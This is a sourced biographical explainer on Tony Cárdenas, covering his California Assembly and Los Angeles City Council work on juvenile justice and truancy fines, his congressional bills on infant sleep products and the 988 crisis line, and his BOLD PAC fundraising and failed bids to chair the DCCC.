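# Tony Cárdenas: a career from the California Assembly and Los Angeles City Council to Congress

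## Who is Tony Cárdenas, and how did he reach Congress?

Tony Cárdenas, born in 1963, is a Democratic politician from the San Fernando Valley, the largely suburban northern part of Los Angeles. He served in the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, from 1996 to 2002, on the Los Angeles City Council from 2003 to 2013, and in the US House of Representatives from 2013 to 2025. He represented roughly the same area in all three jobs, the mostly Latino north-east of the Valley.

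Cárdenas grew up in Pacoima, finished San Fernando High School in 1981 and graduated from UC Santa Barbara in 1986. Sources disagree about his degree. The congressional directory, reproduced in Voteview's *CÁRDENAS, Tony (1963-)*, lists a B.A. with no subject. *Inventory of the Tony Cardenas Papers* (Sarmiento, 2014), the California State Archives' guide to his legislative files, lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, which other biographies describe as a B.S. *The Three Gauchos on the Hill*, Thurlow's profile in the university's alumni magazine, is the nearest thing to a university record. It confirms the class of 1986 but describes him as a mechanical engineering major. He probably studied engineering, and more accounts favor electrical than mechanical. The B.A. looks like a mistake because engineering degrees are normally B.S. degrees, but only the registrar could settle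 the question.

After college he worked as an engineering specialist at Hewlett-Packard, Sarmiento writes, and then went into real estate, where he ran his own company in Pacoima. The congressional directory adds "insurance agent," with no employer or dates. (Sarmiento needs some care too. He has Cárdenas elected in 1997, a year late, and puts him in the wrong council district.)

### The first campaign

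Cárdenas got into politics in 1995, when term limits were about to push Assemblyman Richard Katz out of the 39th District seat. He had never run for office. His campaign manager, Alex Padilla, then 22 and later a US senator, had never managed a campaign, according to Bunk's *The Rise and Stumbles of the San Fernando Valley Latino Political Machine*.

Although Latinos made up two-thirds of the district's population, they were probably only a third of the Democrats who could vote in the primary, and past Latino turnout suggested that about a quarter of those would vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Latino Assembly Hopeful Seeks to Defy Tradition* (November 1995). Cárdenas ran as a businessman with "Valley values" and told the paper, "This is not a Latino thing." The Latino Legislative Caucus, a group of Latino state lawmakers, was also raising money for him. An aide to Howard Berman,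 the local congressman, said the caucus had pressed for everyone to get behind one Latino candidate, but Cárdenas said he knew of no such calls.

He won the primary, the decisive contest in such a Democratic district, and beat the Republican, Ollie McCaulley, 72 percent to 28 in November 1996. The Assembly vote counts below come from *Tony Cardenas*, an entry in JoinCalifornia, an online archive of state elections.

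| Election | Seat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Assembly, 39th District | Won with 72% (41,798 votes) |
| 1998 | Assembly, 39th District | Won with 87% (41,841 votes) |
| 2000 | Assembly, 39th District | Won with 78% (54,466 votes) |
| 2002 | City Council, 2nd District | Lost by 225 votes, 49.6% to 50.4% |
| 2003 | City Council, 6th District | Won with 69% |
| 2007 | City Council, 6th District | Won with 66% |
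| 2011 | City Council, 6th District | Won with 58% |

In Roll Call's *Rep. Tony Cárdenas on his legacy and Latinos’ electoral shift*, from December 2024, Cárdenas said that his 1996 win made him "the first Latino to get elected in the San Fernando Valley's history." That is wrong as stated, because Richard Alarcón won a Los Angeles City Council seat in the north-east Valley in June 1993, by 234 votes out of nearly 19,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Final Vote Tally Confirms Alarcon’s Council Victory* described him then as the first Latino elected to the council from the Valley. Alarcón's district lay entirely inside the Assembly district that Cárdenas later won. The small city of San Fernando, also in the Valley, had a Latino councilman, Raul Godinez, by 1995.

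The narrower claim that Cárdenas was the first Latino state legislator from the Valley holds up. The Los Angeles Times' *39th District’s Cardenas Becomes 1st Latino Legislator From Valley* reported it right after the election and quoted Alarcón, who was then a councilman. Roll Call condensed its interview, so it may have cut a qualifier.

### Sacramento, and the Schiff-Cárdenas Act

Cárdenas rose quickly, like others in the Assembly, because term limits kept opening senior seats. He chaired the Budget Committee in 1999 and 2000. Thurlow retells a story from those years that Cárdenas is fond of. Angry at how few underrepresented minority students the University of California was admitting, he wrote into the Assembly's budget language that the university was "failing California" and threatened to withhold all its state funding. The chancellor of his old campus brokered a truce that included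 language reinforcing existing enrollment programs, and the campus got money for a psychology building. The story gives only Cárdenas's side, but it suggests how much influence a budget chairman can have through budget language.

Official biographies credit him with much more from this period, including 78,000 new classroom seats in Los Angeles and over $650 million for school construction there. It is hard to know how much of this was due to him, because a state budget needs the approval of both houses and the governor, and outsiders can see little of a chairman's influence on any one item.

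Cárdenas's authorship of AB 1913, a California law passed in 2000, is much easier to document. The Schiff-Cárdenas Juvenile Justice Crime Prevention Act, named after him and Adam Schiff, then a state senator, gives counties state money to keep young people from committing crimes. The California State Auditor's *Juvenile Justice Crime Prevention Act* (2020) has the fullest account of how the law works.

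The state divides the money among counties by population. It comes from vehicle license fees, partly as a guaranteed annual sum and partly as a "growth" payment that depends on how much the fees bring in. The statewide total rose from $107 million in the 2013–14 fiscal year to $159 million in 2018–19. Los Angeles County got $41 million of the 2018–19 total, about a quarter.

In return, each county must set up a Juvenile Justice Coordinating Council. The chief probation officer chairs it, and the members include a prosecutor, a public defender, the sheriff's department, schools, mental health and social services officials, and nonprofits that work with minors. The council writes a plan and updates it every year. In the plan, it must assess existing services, identify the neighborhoods and schools with the highest risk of juvenile crime, set out a range of responses to offending, and describe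 the programs the county will pay for.

Counties can spend the money on nearly any approach that fits the plan and has proved effective against juvenile crime, such as counseling or job-readiness training. The programs can serve young offenders and also "at-risk" youth who have done nothing wrong, a group the Act does not explicitly define. In practice, four of the five counties that the auditor examined spent most or all of their 2017–18 money on probation-run programs that mainly served juvenile offenders.

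Every year, each county must tell the state what it spent and on which programs. Counties also had to report how participants fared until 2016, when the Legislature dropped that requirement because a state working group had concluded in 2015 that the figures were little help in judging whether young people in the programs did better than others. Counties now have to explain how their programs may have affected countywide trends, such as the number of arrests. A state board posts the reports and summarizes them for the governor and the Legislature.

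Los Angeles County is the best place to check whether the law works, because it hired outside researchers to find out. *Los Angeles County Juvenile Justice Crime Prevention Act* (Fain, Turner and Greathouse, 2015), a study from the research organization RAND, compared participants in 2013–14 with other young people on six outcomes: arrests, incarceration, probation violations, and completion of probation, restitution and community service. Participants mostly did slightly better. When the comparison group came from an earlier period, only a few of the differences were statistically significant. Comparing groups from the same period is fairer because both face the same police and courts, but most of the programs compared this way were small and showed no significant difference. One exception was probation supervision based in high schools, whose participants did better on four of the six outcomes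 and no worse on the other two.

That is mildly encouraging, but it covers only one county, and the auditor's statewide findings are worse. Mendocino County had not had a coordinating council since 2009 but kept receiving funding, and as many as ten other counties may have lacked one too. Los Angeles's council did not have all its required members until May 2018. The five counties had made only limited changes to plans they first wrote in 2001, and none had shown in its reports that its programs were effective. Los Angeles had not collected information on the participants in one of its largest programs. The state board posted reports with obvious errors and had no power to make counties comply.

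Follow-up has been patchy. The California State Auditor's *Report 2019-116 Recommendation Responses* records that by June 2022 the Legislature had not acted on the recommendation that the board check county reports for a meaningful analysis of results. According to the auditor's *Report 2019-116 Recommendation 20 Responses*, the board said in March 2025 that it had begun reviewing what counties send in, but by then its juvenile grant duties had moved to another agency.

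RAND has kept working for Los Angeles County but now studies a different question. Whitaker, Mendoza-Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Juvenile Justice Crime Prevention Act–Funded Programs for At-Promise Youth*, interviewed staff and reviewed program data from 2019 to 2023 to see what helps or hinders the work. The programs mostly serve Black and Hispanic youth aged ten to 18, after school and on weekends, in parks and public housing. Staff with local roots helped, while thin funding, too few workers and the difficulty of getting young people to the sites safely hindered the work. The findings are useful to people who run such programs, but they don't show whether the Act reduced crime. Nobody seems to have established whether it did for California as a whole.

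### Gang intervention at City Hall

In March 2002, near the end of his third and last permitted term in the Assembly, Cárdenas ran for the Los Angeles City Council in the 2nd District and lost to Wendy Greuel by 225 votes. A year later he won in the 6th District, which included Pacoima, Arleta, Sun Valley and Panorama City, and he held the seat until he left for Congress.

Cárdenas continued his work on juvenile justice on the Los Angeles City Council, where he chaired a temporary committee on gang violence and youth development. The committee's main product was the Community-Based Gang Intervention Model, which the council passed unanimously on February 13, 2008. Gang intervention here means sending people who know gang life, often because they have lived it, to work directly with gang members. The city had paid for such work for years without an agreed definition, so it was difficult to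 say who was qualified or what contractors had to provide.

In *A Guide for Understanding Effective Community-Based Gang Intervention*, Cárdenas sets out a model with two "prongs." One is street work, which means mediating between rival gangs, negotiating and maintaining ceasefires, and dispelling rumors before someone acts on them. The other is a set of services for gang members and their families, such as mental health care, job training, schooling and tattoo removal. The two are meant to run at the same time, on the theory that a truce won't last if gang members have nothing else to do, and that a job program won't reach people who are being shot at. Mentoring and help for people coming out of prison belong to both.

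The guide also argues for intervention and prevention programs on cost. California was spending about $252,000 a year to lock up one young person in a state facility, against $1,200 to $1,300 for a place in one of these programs. Cárdenas attributes the second figure to the legislators who wrote the Juvenile Justice Crime Prevention bill, of whom he was one. The comparison overstates the savings, since most people in the programs would not otherwise have been in a state facility. The savings depend on how many people the programs keep out, which the guide's comparison does not include.

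According to city records, Cárdenas's committee convened the advisory group, intervention workers designed much of the model, and the council adopted it. The records also show that Cárdenas wrote the July 2008 motion that moved the city's gang programs from a city department to Mayor Antonio Villaraigosa's office. With about $26 million, that office concentrated on 12 zones with heavy gang violence.

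Accounts differ on where the mayor's office got its approach to gang intervention. In the Los Angeles City Council's *Ad Hoc Committee on Gang Violence and Youth Development Committee Report* (2009), Cárdenas and his colleagues wrote that the office had built its intervention work on their model. WitnessLA, a local news site that covers criminal justice, traced it to CeaseFire, a Chicago program that also sent former gang members into the streets to prevent retaliation. The official who ran the mayor's effort wrote in Zócalo Public Square that the mayor had hired him to develop the new approach. These accounts could all be partly true, since the street half of Cárdenas's model looks a lot like CeaseFire. But the committee's claim to have supplied the model deserves some skepticism because it was assessing its own work.

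The committee pointed to eight parks where the city ran evening programs and extra intervention in the summer of 2008, and where gang homicides nearby fell by 86 percent. That is a large drop, but it covers one summer and a handful of places, and killings in any small area vary widely from year to year. The committee gave no matching figure for similar neighborhoods without the programs.

The committee criticized the mayor's office more harshly than one might expect, given that Cárdenas's own motion had put the programs there. The council could ask that office for information but could not instruct or audit it, and the committee wanted a separate city department to take over. In July 2009, Representative Diane Watson introduced a federal bill to spread the committee's model nationally and named the bill after Cárdenas.

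### The daytime curfew

His other big council project, smaller in scope and easier to check, concerned a Los Angeles law that since 1995 had made it an offense for minors to be out in public during school hours. Police used the law against students who were late as well as truants. KCUR's *To Get Kids To Class, LA Softens Its Hard Line* (2013) described a late student who took two buses to school and spent 45 minutes on each. Police stopped and handcuffed him as he arrived, and he got a $350 fine. Teachers said some students who missed a connection went home because they feared getting a ticket.

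Police wrote more than 47,000 of these tickets in about five years, 88 percent of them to Black and Latino students, according to the ACLU of Southern California, which backed Cárdenas's motion to change the law. Students whose parents drove them to school were rarely ticketed, since the curfew covered only unaccompanied minors. Truancy rose from 5 percent to more than 28 percent over the same period, according to state figures in Our Weekly's *Truancy laws get a much needed revamping* (2012). It is hard to argue that the tickets were working, though the increase doesn't show that they made truancy worse.

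Estimates of what a truancy ticket cost vary widely. The base fine was $250. With fees and court costs, the total could reach $400 or more according to the Center for Public Integrity (2012), and over $800 according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. City Council scales back truancy law* (2012). Cárdenas cited $1,075. His later official biographies give the figure as "up to $500" and credit him with eliminating the fines.

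The council voted unanimously for Cárdenas's amendments on February 22, 2012. Under the City of Los Angeles' *An ordinance amending Section 45.04 of the Los Angeles Municipal Code*, a student heading toward school is no longer breaking the law, however late. If police stop someone within three blocks of school in the first hour, they must presume the student is going there unless the facts show otherwise. The penalty for a first or second offense is an attendance plan or up to 20 hours of community service, tutoring or similar activities. From the third offense on, a court may still impose a fine of up to $20, which fees could raise to $155. Cárdenas had wanted no fines, but settled for the $20 maximum after three years of negotiation with the police, the courts and the school board.

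A fair amount of the change had already happened by the time the council voted. In April 2011 the police department agreed with civil rights lawyers to stop ticketing students during the first hour of class, and tickets fell 51.8 percent over the next few months from a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Activists press council to ease truancy fines*. In January 2012 the county's presiding juvenile judge, Michael Nash, told court officers to stop imposing curfew fines, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The ordinance made these changes harder to undo. Cárdenas sponsored and negotiated it, but students had also campaigned for it for months, in graduation gowns and orange jumpsuits, and The LA Local put them at the forefront of the victory.

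The rest of his council record is less well documented. JoinCalifornia's entry confirms that he and Alarcón, by then a colleague again, co-wrote the 2008 ordinance requiring owners to spay or neuter most pets. The official biographies also credit him with creating an animal cruelty task force, pushing the city's utility toward wind and solar power, and adding more than 100 acres of parks. These claims may well be right, but it is difficult to tell which projects he started and which he only voted for.

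Cárdenas's last council meeting was in December 2012, a month after he won a seat in Congress. Merl, in *L.A. Council gives Tony Cardenas emotional send-off*, noted that he had been the underdog in his first race for the Assembly. He was the heavy favorite in the congressional race, which was for a new district whose lines reflected the area's growing Latino population.

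## What did he do in the House and on its Energy and Commerce Committee?

Cárdenas easily won the seat in the new 29th District. Adam Schiff's district had used that number before the state redrew the map. California puts all the candidates for a House seat on one primary ballot and sends the top two to November, whatever their party. In the June 2012 primary, Cárdenas took 64 percent, ahead of David Hernandez, an independent who was president of the San Fernando Chamber of Commerce, with 22 percent, and Richard Valdez, with 14. He beat Hernandez 74 percent to 26 in November. Voters re-elected Cárdenas five times, from 2014 to 2022. In 2016 he defeated Richard Alarcón, his former colleague on the City Council.

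Cárdenas joined the Energy and Commerce Committee in 2015, at the start of his second term. The committee handles health care, energy, telecommunications, consumer protection and much technology policy, and members who sit on it have a much better chance of passing a bill on almost any of those subjects. He served on its Health subcommittee and its Consumer Protection and Commerce subcommittee, and was vice chair of the second from 2019 to 2023, while Democrats controlled the House.

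A vice chair runs meetings when the chair is away and has little other formal power. But the job made Cárdenas a close partner of the chair, Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, who put her name on his most successful bill. Pallone (2023), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, credited him with leading "several of our key efforts to put consumers first." Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, was speaking at a hearing on AI in health care just after Cárdenas had announced his retirement, an occasion when people are generous with praise. But the one example Pallone gave, a law on infant sleep products, is easy to check.

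### The Safe Sleep for Babies Act

The law bans inclined sleepers and crib bumpers, which many parents thought were safe. Inclined sleepers hold a baby at an angle, which can block the airway. Crib bumpers are pads or covers for the sides of a crib, meant to prevent knocks and trapped limbs, but babies can suffocate against them or get caught in them. Pallone told the House that by June 2021 at least 94 infant deaths had been linked to inclined sleepers and 107 to bumpers (Congressional Record, *Safe Sleep for Babies Act of 2021*, 2021).

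The best-known inclined sleeper was the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of them in April 2019, the same month Consumer Reports published an investigation of babies' deaths in the sleepers. At least eight more babies died in them after the recall. Other companies' inclined sleepers stayed on the market.

The House passed a first version of the ban in 2019, but it stalled in the Senate. Cárdenas introduced it again with Schakowsky on May 13, 2021, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Cárdenas, Schakowsky Introduce Safe Sleep for Babies Act* (2021). The House passed it that June with support from the subcommittee's senior Republican, Gus Bilirakis. The Senate passed it on May 3, 2022, and President Biden signed it on May 16.

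U.S. Congress' *Safe Sleep for Babies Act of 2021* (2022) covers any product with a sleep surface tilted more than ten degrees that is "intended, marketed, or designed" for babies up to a year old to sleep in. The ten-degree limit matches the finding of an independent expert hired by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) that steeper products were dangerous. The bumper ban includes padded bumpers, vinyl guards and covers for individual slats, but not unpadded mesh liners.

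Under CPSC's *Safe Sleep for Babies Act Business Guidance*, nobody has been allowed to make these products for sale, sell them or import them since November 12, 2022. The ban covers old stock, but not the use of a sleeper that a family already owns.

The CPSC had approved its own safety standard for infant sleep products in June 2021, so it was fair to ask whether Congress needed to act at all. Pallone argued that it did, because the agency's standard would not take effect for some time and no federal standard dealt with crib bumpers. He was right about crib bumpers, but legislation turned out not to be faster. The standard took effect in June 2022 and the ban five months later, largely because the Senate was slow.

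Cárdenas's third argument may be his best. The agency's standard applied to products "marketed or intended" for sleep, and only for babies up to five months old, so a manufacturer might escape it by calling a sleeper something else. He argued that if a product's design soothes a baby to sleep, "it must be safe for sleep." The Act includes the word "designed" for this reason. When the commission adopted two rules to carry out the Act in August 2023, a statement from CPSC (2023) quoted him and warned manufacturers that they could not return an inclined sleeper to the market by renaming it.

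Even if the law worked perfectly, its effect would be hard to see in national statistics. There were 107 bumper deaths between 1990 and 2016, about four a year, while some 3,400 American babies die suddenly in their sleep every year. Still, the bumper deaths were avoidable, and the ban places little burden on anyone except the companies selling the products. Enforcement continues on a small scale. In August 2026, CPSC (2026) told parents to throw away about 141 padded bumpers from Budget Baby Boost, a Chinese retailer.

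This is the clearest legislative success of his time in Congress. He sponsored the bill and brought it back after it failed, and it became law under its own name.

### 988, the mental health crisis line

Cárdenas's claim to credit for 988 is weaker. When Roll Call asked for his biggest accomplishments, he began with health care and named 988, the number people can call or text in a suicidal or other mental health crisis. People tend to confuse two separate pieces of legislation on 988.

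Cárdenas introduced the 988 Implementation Act on March 17, 2022, four months before the 988 mental health crisis line went live, to fund what happens after someone calls. Congress had designated the number in a 2020 law that Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-wrote. That law also let states add a surcharge to phone bills to pay for the service. MindSite News' *New Federal Bill Would Boost Funding for 988 Mental Health Crisis Line* (2022) distinguishes Cárdenas's bill from the 2020 law.

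People in a crisis, or their relatives, often had nobody to call but the police, and Cárdenas wanted to change that. "Time and again, we've seen repeating tragedies of law enforcement killing people," he told reporters, according to LAist. At the same press conference, Taun Hall said her son Miles, who died in June 2019, might have lived if 988 had existed.

A new phone number does little about this if the person who answers has nobody to send. Cárdenas's formula was that there had to be "someone to call, someone to come and somewhere to go," and the bill had a part for each:

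- Someone to call: more federal money for the Lifeline, the network of local centers that answers 988.
- Someone to come: mobile crisis teams, which travel to the person. Livingston (2022), in *Bill backs up new 988 suicide prevention line with funding*, reported $100 million for partnerships with cities on these teams.
- Somewhere to go: crisis centers, as an alternative to an emergency room or a jail cell. NACo's *House introduces bipartisan bill to support implementation of national 988 suicide lifeline* (2022), from the national association of counties, described support for all three kinds of service.

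The bill had 54 cosponsors, only two of them Republicans, and did not advance after March 2022, according to ProPublica's *9–8–8 Implementation Act of 2022* (2022). Cárdenas introduced a new version in July 2023, a year after 988 launched. The number was working by then, but states still needed help responding to callers, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Tony Cárdenas, *The 988 Implementation Act*. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the bill again in September 2026, according to the Office of Rep. McClellan (2026). Some of his provisions may have become law as parts of larger bills, as often happens with stalled legislation, but the full package has not.

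Use of the 988 line has grown quickly. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) counted over 23 million calls, texts and chats from the July 2022 launch to March 2026. Volume was 15 percent higher than a year earlier and nearly 50 percent higher than two years earlier, and it had passed 600,000 contacts a month. Open Minds' *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health* (2026), which covers the federal contract to run the line for another five years, put the total at more than 25 million, including sign-language video calls.

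GAO, Congress's audit office, found that between the launch and September 2025, the volume of texts rose about 260 percent, compared with 87 percent for calls and 23 percent for chats. The centers also answered a growing share of calls, while their answer rates for texts and chats went up and down.

None of this measures how many people the line misses. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. A count of contacts also can't show whether a trained team or the police turned up when a caller needed someone in person. Cárdenas's bill was mostly about that in-person response, the part Congress has been slowest to fund.

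Cárdenas advocated for 988 and sponsored a bill to expand it. He did not create it, though his answer to Roll Call could suggest that he did.

### The Latino museum

Of his achievements, he seemed fondest of the National Museum of the American Latino. He told Roll Call that some people might not think it a big deal, but Latinos had lived here for 500 years, since before the United States existed, and deserved to have their history "properly told."

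The law, which Congress passed in December 2020 as part of a year-end spending package, establishes the museum within the Smithsonian Institution. The same package created a women's history museum. José Serrano, a New York Democrat, sponsored the House bill for the Latino museum. Cárdenas was one of many supporters, and the "we" in his "we got the Latino museum bill signed" is best read as Latino members and their allies together. The law left the Smithsonian to find a site, raise money and put up a building.

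### Solitary confinement of young people

In Congress, Cárdenas continued to work on juvenile justice and proposed limits on holding young people in solitary confinement. The First Step Act, a bipartisan overhaul of federal prisons and sentencing that became law in December 2018, included a ban on the practice for juveniles in federal custody.

*The First Step Act on Solitary Confinement* (2019) explains that the ban lets staff put a young person alone in a cell or room only as a temporary response to behavior that poses "a serious and immediate risk of physical harm," and never as punishment. The ban protects juveniles charged in federal court, including those charged as adults, but not young people in immigration custody. It does not apply to state and county facilities, which hold most of the young people locked up in the United States.

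How much Cárdenas contributed to this is doubtful. Juvenile Law Center (2018), which had campaigned against the practice for years, thanked Senator Cory Booker for getting the provision included. Cárdenas was working toward the same goal, but that is not enough to credit him with the ban.

### A loyal Democrat, with an exception

Cárdenas belonged to the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats who tend to be friendlier to business than the party's left. He also voted reliably with his party, and FiveThirtyEight found that by October 2021 he had sided with President Biden's stated position every time. That count covers only the first nine months of Biden's term, and party leaders decide what reaches the floor, so the record is less remarkable than it sounds.

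He broke with most of his party on September 29, 2022, over the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the federal antitrust agencies and pay a fee, and Congress had not updated the fees since 2001. The bill had three parts, set out in the Congressional Record's *Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act of 2022* (2022):

- It cut the fees for most deals under $1 billion and raised them for bigger ones. The top fee went from $280,000 to $2.25 million, for deals worth $5 billion or more.
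- It required merging companies to disclose subsidies from countries that the United States treats as threats, such as China.
- It let state attorneys general keep their federal antitrust lawsuits in the court they had chosen. Until then, a panel of judges could move such cases and combine them with similar ones elsewhere.

The bill passed 242 to 184. Thirty-nine Republicans voted for it and 16 Democrats against, according to Akin Gump's *House Passes Bipartisan Three-Bill Antitrust Package* (2022). Cárdenas voted no, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act of 2022* (2022). Eleven of the 16 Democrats who voted no were from California.

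Zoe Lofgren, one of those Californians, made the Democratic case against the bill. She supported the first two parts but objected to the third. She argued that combining cases prevents contradictory rulings, and she feared that the attorney general of Texas would use antitrust suits to stop platforms from finding and removing posts that break their rules. Supporters answered that federal antitrust cases were already exempt from being moved and that states deserved the same treatment.

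Many Californians voted no, and the state's technology companies are one possible explanation. Lofgren rejected that reading of the bill, saying the change applied to all businesses. She pointed out that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed it. Cárdenas did not necessarily share her reasons. The bill went on to the Senate, and Congress included a version of it in the year-end spending law that December.

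## What was his role in the Hispanic Caucus and his party, and why did he leave?

Cárdenas became known among House Democrats for raising money. From 2015 to 2020 he chaired BOLD PAC, the political action committee of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, a group of Hispanic Democrats in Congress who coordinate on policy. He then tried and failed twice to become the leader of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which runs the party's effort to win House seats.

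### BOLD PAC

A political action committee, or PAC, collects donations and spends them on elections. The caucus founded this one in 2001 as the Building Our Leadership Diversity PAC, according to Ballotpedia's *CHC Bold PAC*. Federal law lets it give up to $5,000 per election directly to each candidate's campaign. It can also spend unlimited amounts on its own advertising for or against a candidate, as long as it doesn't coordinate with the campaign it is helping.

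In March 2018 Cárdenas told BuzzFeed News that the PAC gave first priority to Hispanic members already in Congress, followed by Latino candidates with a real chance of winning, other Democratic incumbents, and finally non-Hispanic newcomers who were "good on the issues that we care about." Norma Torres, a California congresswoman on the PAC's board, said it focused on districts where Latinos made up at least 20 percent of registered voters. By the 2020 elections it was backing 117 candidates, many in competitive seats, according to CHC BOLD PAC's *BOLD PAC Defends Democratic House Majority*.

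According to The Hill's *Cárdenas spotlights his track record as he angles for DCCC chair appointment*, Cárdenas began campaigning for the chairmanship in 2013, his first year in the House, when he pitched a plan for the PAC over dinner to Bob Menendez of New Jersey, then the caucus's only senator. He promised to double or triple its roughly $1 million. "People laughed," he recalled in Latinovations' *Rep. Tony Cardenas (D-Calif) is Expanding the Latino Presence* (2017). They elected him anyway in 2014, at the end of his first term, in a secret ballot against Joaquín Castro of Texas.

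He easily exceeded that promise. The table gives the PAC's receipts for each two-year election cycle. The 2014 and 2018 totals come from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, collected in ProPublica's *Committee For Hispanic Causes/Building Our Leadership Diversity Pac (Chc Bold Pac)* and *Chc Bold Pac*. BuzzFeed News reported the 2016 figure, and The Hill reported the 2020 one. The last two totals in the table are the PAC's own count, from a statement by CHC BOLD PAC (2024).

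| Cycle | Chair | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ben Ray Luján | $945,000 |
| 2016 | Tony Cárdenas | $6.1 million |
| 2018 | Tony Cárdenas | $11.4 million |
| 2020 | Tony Cárdenas | More than $18 million |
| 2022 | Ruben Gallego | $13.4 million |
| 2024 | Linda Sánchez | $13.6 million by August |

"Tony blew the roof off," Luján told The Hill. Cárdenas built an organization before spending heavily on races. California had tightened its fundraising rules while he was in politics there, which taught him to hire lawyers before planning fundraising. The PAC also hired a political director and set about buying a building near the Democratic National Committee's headquarters. It began taking sides in primaries, which he said had been "uncomfortable" before. One of its candidates, Sylvia Garcia, won the 2018 primary for a safe Democratic seat in Texas.

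It is harder to say how much of the growth was due to him. The PAC was already growing from a small base. It raised about $60,000 in the first half of 2009 and about $313,000 in the first half of 2013, according to ProPublica's *Chc Bold Pac MID-YEAR Filings*. In Cárdenas's first six months it raised $514,000, a good result but roughly in line with the trend. It raised the other $5.6 million of that cycle after June 2015, the month Donald Trump entered the presidential race promising to build a wall on the Mexican border. Torres and other members told BuzzFeed News that opposition to Trump had driven up donations, many of them small gifts made online. Raúl Grijalva of Arizona thought the PAC would have kept growing anyway, but that Trump sped up its growth.

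Trump gave Latino donors a particular reason to give, and Cárdenas had an organization ready to ask them. But Trump can't be the whole explanation for the PAC's growth, because the Congressional Black Caucus's PAC also opposed him and grew by only 30 percent in the 2016 cycle.

The growth also outlasted his tenure. Receipts fell after 2020, but presidential years normally bring in more, and the 2022 total was higher than the one for 2018, the previous midterm. The 2024 figure is less certain because BOLD PAC announced $13.6 million in mid-August, while the FEC data in ProPublica's *Chc Bold Pac* show only $9.9 million through July 31. The PAC may have counted money it raised for candidates but did not receive itself. Reports covering the first weeks of October, just before each election, allow a fairer comparison. ProPublica's *Chc Bold Pac PRE-GENERAL Filings* lists $977,000 for 2020, $692,000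 for 2022 and nearly $1.7 million for 2024.

From January 2019 to June 2020, BOLD PAC gave $1.9 million to candidates and other committees, ranking 46th among all PACs in the FEC's *Top 50 PACs by Contributions to Candidates and Other Committees*. By late September 2020 it had also spent about $1.8 million on its own advertising and similar efforts, according to ProPublica's *Chc Bold Pac Independent Expenditures*. Both totals are small compared with the $18 million it raised, though they exclude the last weeks of the campaign, when spending peaks.

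### Did other minority PACs follow?

In his exit interview with Roll Call, Cárdenas made a bigger claim about his influence, saying that all the PACs for minority members now raise "millions and millions of dollars" and had not done so before he took over BOLD PAC.

He is right about the earlier period. The Black Caucus's PAC raised $866,000 in the 2014 cycle, according to ProPublica's *Congressional Black Caucus PAC*, slightly less than BOLD PAC. The Black Caucus PAC's fundraising then rose from $1.1 million in 2016 to $3.1 million in 2018, $6.6 million in 2022 and $8.9 million in 2024. But "all" is an exaggeration, since ASPIRE PAC, the PAC of Asian American and Pacific Islander members, raised $324,000 in the 2018 cycle and $1.1 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Aspire Pac*.

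BOLD PAC grew first, so the other PACs may have learned from it, but their growth also had causes unrelated to Cárdenas. The Black Caucus's PAC took in almost $1.5 million in June 2020 alone, mostly in small gifts, according to ProPublica's *Congressional Black Caucus Pac July 2020 Monthly Report* (2020). That was the month of the largest protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

### A seat in leadership, and two bids for the DCCC

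The BOLD PAC chairmanship seems to have been the only post he held in the Hispanic Caucus. He also held one post in the wider party. In December 2016 House Democrats elected him Caucus Leadership Representative, a leadership seat for members who had served five terms or fewer, according to *Pelosi Announces Results of DCCC, DPCC, Caucus Leadership Representative Elections* (2016), from Nancy Pelosi's office. The three top House Democrats had each been in Congress for more than 20 years, and newer members wanted a voice. *Rep. Tony Cárdenas*, a profile from CHCI, the Hispanic Caucus's educational institute, lists him in the seat during the 2017–2018 Congress.

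In November 2020 Cárdenas ran against Sean Patrick Maloney of New York to chair the DCCC. It was the obvious next step, since Luján had gone from BOLD PAC to the DCCC and led it when Democrats won the House in 2018.

The Hispanic Caucus endorsed Cárdenas. In a letter to colleagues, the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2020) argued that the party's leaders should look more like its voters and pointed out that Latinos were 18 percent of the population. To show that he could work for everyone, it noted that BOLD PAC under him had supported more than 150 non-Hispanic incumbents and candidates from across the party's ideological range. The letter credited him with helping to raise the number of Hispanic members from 25 to nearly 40, and its letterhead lists 38. It is unclear how many of them would have won without BOLD PAC.

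Maloney had a simpler case. He kept winning a district north of New York City that had voted for Trump, and he argued that he knew how to win the kind of seat that decides control of the House, The Hill's *Maloney to lead Democrats’ campaign arm* reported. He also knew well how the committee worked. The timing helped him because Democrats had just lost seats they expected to hold and were entering the new Congress with their smallest majority in more than a century, according to Roll Call's *Rep. Sean Patrick Maloney chosen to chair DCCC* (2020). Cárdenas had a much better fundraising record but came from a safe seat.

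Maloney beat Cárdenas by 119 votes to 107 in a secret ballot on December 3, 2020, a result that seven members could have reversed by switching their votes.

He kept working on campaigns and led BOLD PAC's independent spending program, which spent about $5.3 million in the 2022 cycle, according to the FEC. He was preparing to challenge Maloney again when Maloney lost his House seat that November. Three days after the election, Cárdenas (2022) wrote to his colleagues to ask for their support. He cited the more than $35 million raised in six years at BOLD PAC, which matches the totals above, and another $800,000 he had recently raised and given to help Democrats. He promised better services for members, a more diverse staff, and more attention to groups of voters the party had overlooked.

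His opponent was another Californian, Ami Bera, who stressed his work with "front-liners," the party's members in competitive districts. Cárdenas had lost to a similar argument two years earlier. Steven Horsford, who held one of those districts in Nevada, told The Hill that Cárdenas had visited several times to meet volunteers and canvassers.

The two men never faced a vote, because House Democrats changed their rules to let their new leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appoint the DCCC chair. Members then became wary of lobbying in public for either man, and Jeffries chose Suzan DelBene of Washington State instead. The change probably hurt Cárdenas, whose strength was the number of colleagues who owed him something.

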